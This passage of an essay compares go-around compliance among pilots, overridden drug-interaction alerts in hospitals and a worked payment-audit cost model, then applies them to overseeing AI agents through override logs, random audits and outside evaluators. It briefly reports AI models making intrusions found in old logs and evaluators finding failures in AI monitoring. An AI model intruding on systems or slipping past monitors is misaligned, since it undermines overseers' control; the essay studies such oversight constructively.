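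The main difference was that the pilots who landed had seen less danger than those who went around. They also felt more pressure from peers, and only 13% remembered somebody in the cockpit prompting a go-around, compared with 56% of those who went around. Fear of the airline explains very little of the difference. Both groups expected support for going around, and hardly any pilots worked for a company that reprimanded it.

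According to Blajev and Curtis, the pilots who continued unstable approaches also considered their companies' criteria unrealistic. Pilots in the survey thought they could still correct excess speed or a fast descent as late as about 500 feet. The Foundation's guidelines required a stable approach by 1,000 feet in poor visibility, but only by 500 feet in clear weather.

Some of this was probably good judgement. Pilots who recalled going around had more often met wind shear (20% compared with 13%), poor visibility (19% compared with 10%) and a wet or icy runway (12% compared with 6%). But everyone in the survey had survived the approach and described it about three years later on average. A safe landing may have made them remember the danger as smaller than it was, as outcome bias would predict.

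Going around also has risks. Crews report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, and Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew should go around only when landing would be riskier. A Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, concluded that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. But just over half of the landing excursions followed a stable approach that went wrong only at the end, so a check at 1,000 feet would not have prevented them even if every crew had obeyed it.

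The airlines could have found out how often crews broke the rule. In a second survey, of 128 managers, 116 (91%) worked for companies with a programme that analyses flight data. Only 54 of them gave a compliance rate from the data, and those rates averaged 44%. Blajev and Curtis allow that some of these companies may really have been much better than average. More than a third of managers disagreed that they debriefed every crew that broke the rule. The managers who answered may also have been unusually interested in the subject, since 880 people opened the survey and only 164 finished it.

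Toyota's workers and airline pilots both have permission to stop, but permission doesn't remove every obstacle to stopping. Workers at GM had reason to doubt that their supervisors would respect a stop, while the pilots expected support but doubted that stopping was necessary. Pulling Toyota's cord also brings help at once, whereas a go-around gives the crew extra work. A crew that lands when the rule requires a go-around usually does so safely and may never hear about it again.

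Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines follow up whenever a crew continues an unstable approach, without punishing the crew, set targets for compliance with go-around policy, and install automatic alerts. They think alerts could be the most effective remedy, because a junior pilot would not have to challenge a captain's opinion. They also drafted criteria that would call for fewer go-arounds when the risk is very low, but their review committee wanted an operational trial before the Flight Safety Foundation adopted them. The recommendations are untested, though a couple of airlines told the project team privately that their compliance was close to 100%.

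### The number of false halts

Pilots who consider a rule too strict and doctors who override drug alerts are both complaining about false halts. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of warnings that two drugs may interact, and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Hospitals have tried removing the less useful warnings or making the serious ones stand out.

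The best evidence for removing irrelevant drug-interaction warnings comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker (2023), in *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*, reports that 40% of the interactions assessed were not clinically relevant in intensive care, where staff watch patients continuously. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk combinations. Among 9,887 patients, high-risk combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 doses given. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the estimated reduction was 12%. Patients were also monitored better and spent less time in intensive care.

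Removing alerts may not explain all of that improvement. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so in the other four the trial added alerts instead of removing them. The main result was also a count of dangerous combinations, not injuries, although the shorter stays suggest that patients benefited.

Evidence for sorting alerts by severity is weaker. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked alerts by severity, but only 34% at the hospital that did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the 100% rate may mean that the software did not let doctors override those alerts.

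*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that a large academic medical centre showed staff 48 alerts per patient admission, of which reviewers judged 92% clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, cutting the number of alerts by 75% and improving acceptance. If the redesign kept every significant alert, the share of alerts that were significant would have risen from 8% to about 32%. But without a count of any significant alerts the redesign removed, nobody can tell whether patients were safer.

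*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that prescribers in the practices it studied accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, far more than the roughly 10% in the pooled studies of interaction warnings. Their software had already screened out many unimportant alerts. This fits the idea that people take alerts more seriously when fewer of them are unnecessary, but these practices may have differed from other workplaces to begin with.

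Narrow alerts can also change what pharmacies dispense. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* reviews a study in which pharmacists dispensed eight dangerous drug pairs 31% less often after the alerts began. In a randomized trial, alerts that combined prescriptions with laboratory results cut the share of inappropriate doses from 49% to 33%. Both studies added alerts, so they support interrupting people in specific cases but not interrupting them less often overall.

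A hospital that removes alerts has to keep the ones that protect patients. One study in the review by Poly and colleagues found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. If the people who judged the overrides knew what had happened to each patient, outcome bias could have widened that gap.

Allergy alerts could be safer to cut. Masud and colleagues propose using evidence that patients tolerate a drug to identify false alarms. If the hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, had stopped warning about patients who had taken the drug since their allergy was recorded, it would have eliminated about 53,000 of its 101,492 alerts. Doctors might still have ignored the other 49,000, because they were already overriding almost all alerts.

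### The found share

Halving the payment company's false halts wouldn't change its clerks' behaviour. With an average of 247.5 false halts a month instead of 495, the share of wrong payments the company must trace to break even falls from 5.5% to 2.75%, but it still traces only 2%. Overriding every halt would therefore still look cheaper ($4,000 a month, compared with $5,350).

An audit of completed payments works on the other side of the comparison. Suppose auditors examine a random 5% of payments, including those that staff released after a halt, and recognize every wrong one they see. The company already traces 2%, and the audit finds 5% of the remaining 98%, so the found share becomes

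0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%.

This is above the break-even share of 5.5%.

| Visible monthly cost, before paying for the audit | Halts respected | All halts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| False halts | $9,900 | $0 |
| Wrong payments that the company traces (6.9%) | $1,380 | $13,800 |
| **Visible total** | **$11,280** | **$13,800** |

Respecting the halts now looks $2,520 cheaper. That is only a small part of the true saving, which is still $170,100, but it is enough to reverse the manager's conclusion. To reverse it, the auditors need to recognize a little over 71% of the wrong payments they examine.

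Other combinations would work too.

| Change | Break-even found share | Actual found share | Which policy looks cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 2% | Overriding |
| Half as many false halts | 2.75% | 2% | Overriding |
| Each false halt costs $7 instead of $20 | 1.9% | 2% | Respecting, narrowly |
| Audit of 5% | 5.5% | 6.9% | Respecting |
| Half as many false halts, and an audit of 1% | 2.75% | 3.0% | Respecting |

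The third change resembles Toyota's first pull. If a supplier's call reached someone who could release a good payment within minutes, the payment company might not need an audit to see the value of its checks.

Halving the false halts helps only if the system still catches the same bad payments. If the company halved them by raising the threshold for a halt, and lost half of the correct halts too, the break-even share would return to 5.5%. The number of halts would look much better, but another 45 bad payments would go out each month.

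The audit covers about 500 payments a month whether the manager respects halts or overrides them, so its cost hardly affects that choice. But the cost does affect whether the company should run the audit. If the audit leads the manager to respect halts, it is worth running as long as checking each payment costs less than about $340. At $20 each, the audit would cost about $10,000 a month.

A manager who goes by visible costs would have good reason to cancel the audit. Those costs are about $21,000 a month with the audit running and halts respected, compared with $4,000 with no audit and every halt overridden. The decision to audit therefore has to belong to someone whose performance isn't judged on that monthly total.

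Auditors also need to be patient. If staff override every halt, 100 wrong payments go out each month and the audit will almost certainly find at least one. If staff respect the halts, only ten go out, and the audit will find none of them in about 60% of months. A manager could mistake those months for proof that the audit wastes money.

### Overrides and audits in AI deployments

A company that uses AI agents could start by logging every override and reviewing some of them. Hospitals already keep such logs, though the entries can be incomplete. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff overrode 95%, and for 37.7% the log contained no reason. Someone would have had to compare even a complete log with the patients' records, as Park and colleagues did in Seoul.

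To estimate the error rate across everyone, a company would need to review a random sample of overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* instead looked only at the prescribers who overrode the most alerts, which is a good way to find people who need help. With a coding agent, the log would also have to include standing approval rules and bypassed prompts. The hospital studies measured bad overrides but did not test whether reviewing them makes people more careful.

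There is better evidence that searching completed actions finds mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both found intrusions by their models when they searched old logs. But they searched because of another incident, and neither took a routine random sample, so the results don't show how much a regular audit would find.

Random samples have to be large when serious mistakes are rare. If one agent action in 1,000 is a serious mistake, a reviewer has to check about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A company could check more of the actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or changing who has access to a system, and use a smaller random sample to catch mistakes elsewhere. Automated review would reduce how much people have to read, but they would still have to check a sample of its decisions.

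Developers could also publish false halts and wrong actions together. Anthropic did this for auto mode, but not for the August update to its biology safeguards. Readers need both numbers to tell a more accurate safeguard from a looser one, just as they need test scores that give credit for abstaining to tell a knowledgeable model from one that guesses. No one has yet tested whether publishing both changes what developers build.

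The number of wrong actions will be an estimate, so a developer should also publish how many actions it checked. If it finds no serious mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen actions, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. An agent that takes a million actions a day could still make hundreds of serious mistakes in that time.

Outside evaluators have already found important failures. Apollo Research found them in auto mode, and METR and Redwood Research found them in OpenAI's monitoring. These findings support letting outsiders test a system, but they are weaker support for the newer promises to place evaluators inside laboratories, which have not yet produced comparable evidence.

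An evaluator who finds a problem may also lack the authority to stop anything. OpenAI's proposed safety cases give vetoes to its senior leaders, not to outsiders. A laboratory could let evaluators order a short pause that its leaders could lift only by giving written reasons. This would resemble the second pull of Toyota's cord. Like the cord, it would probably work only if evaluators expected to keep their access after using it.
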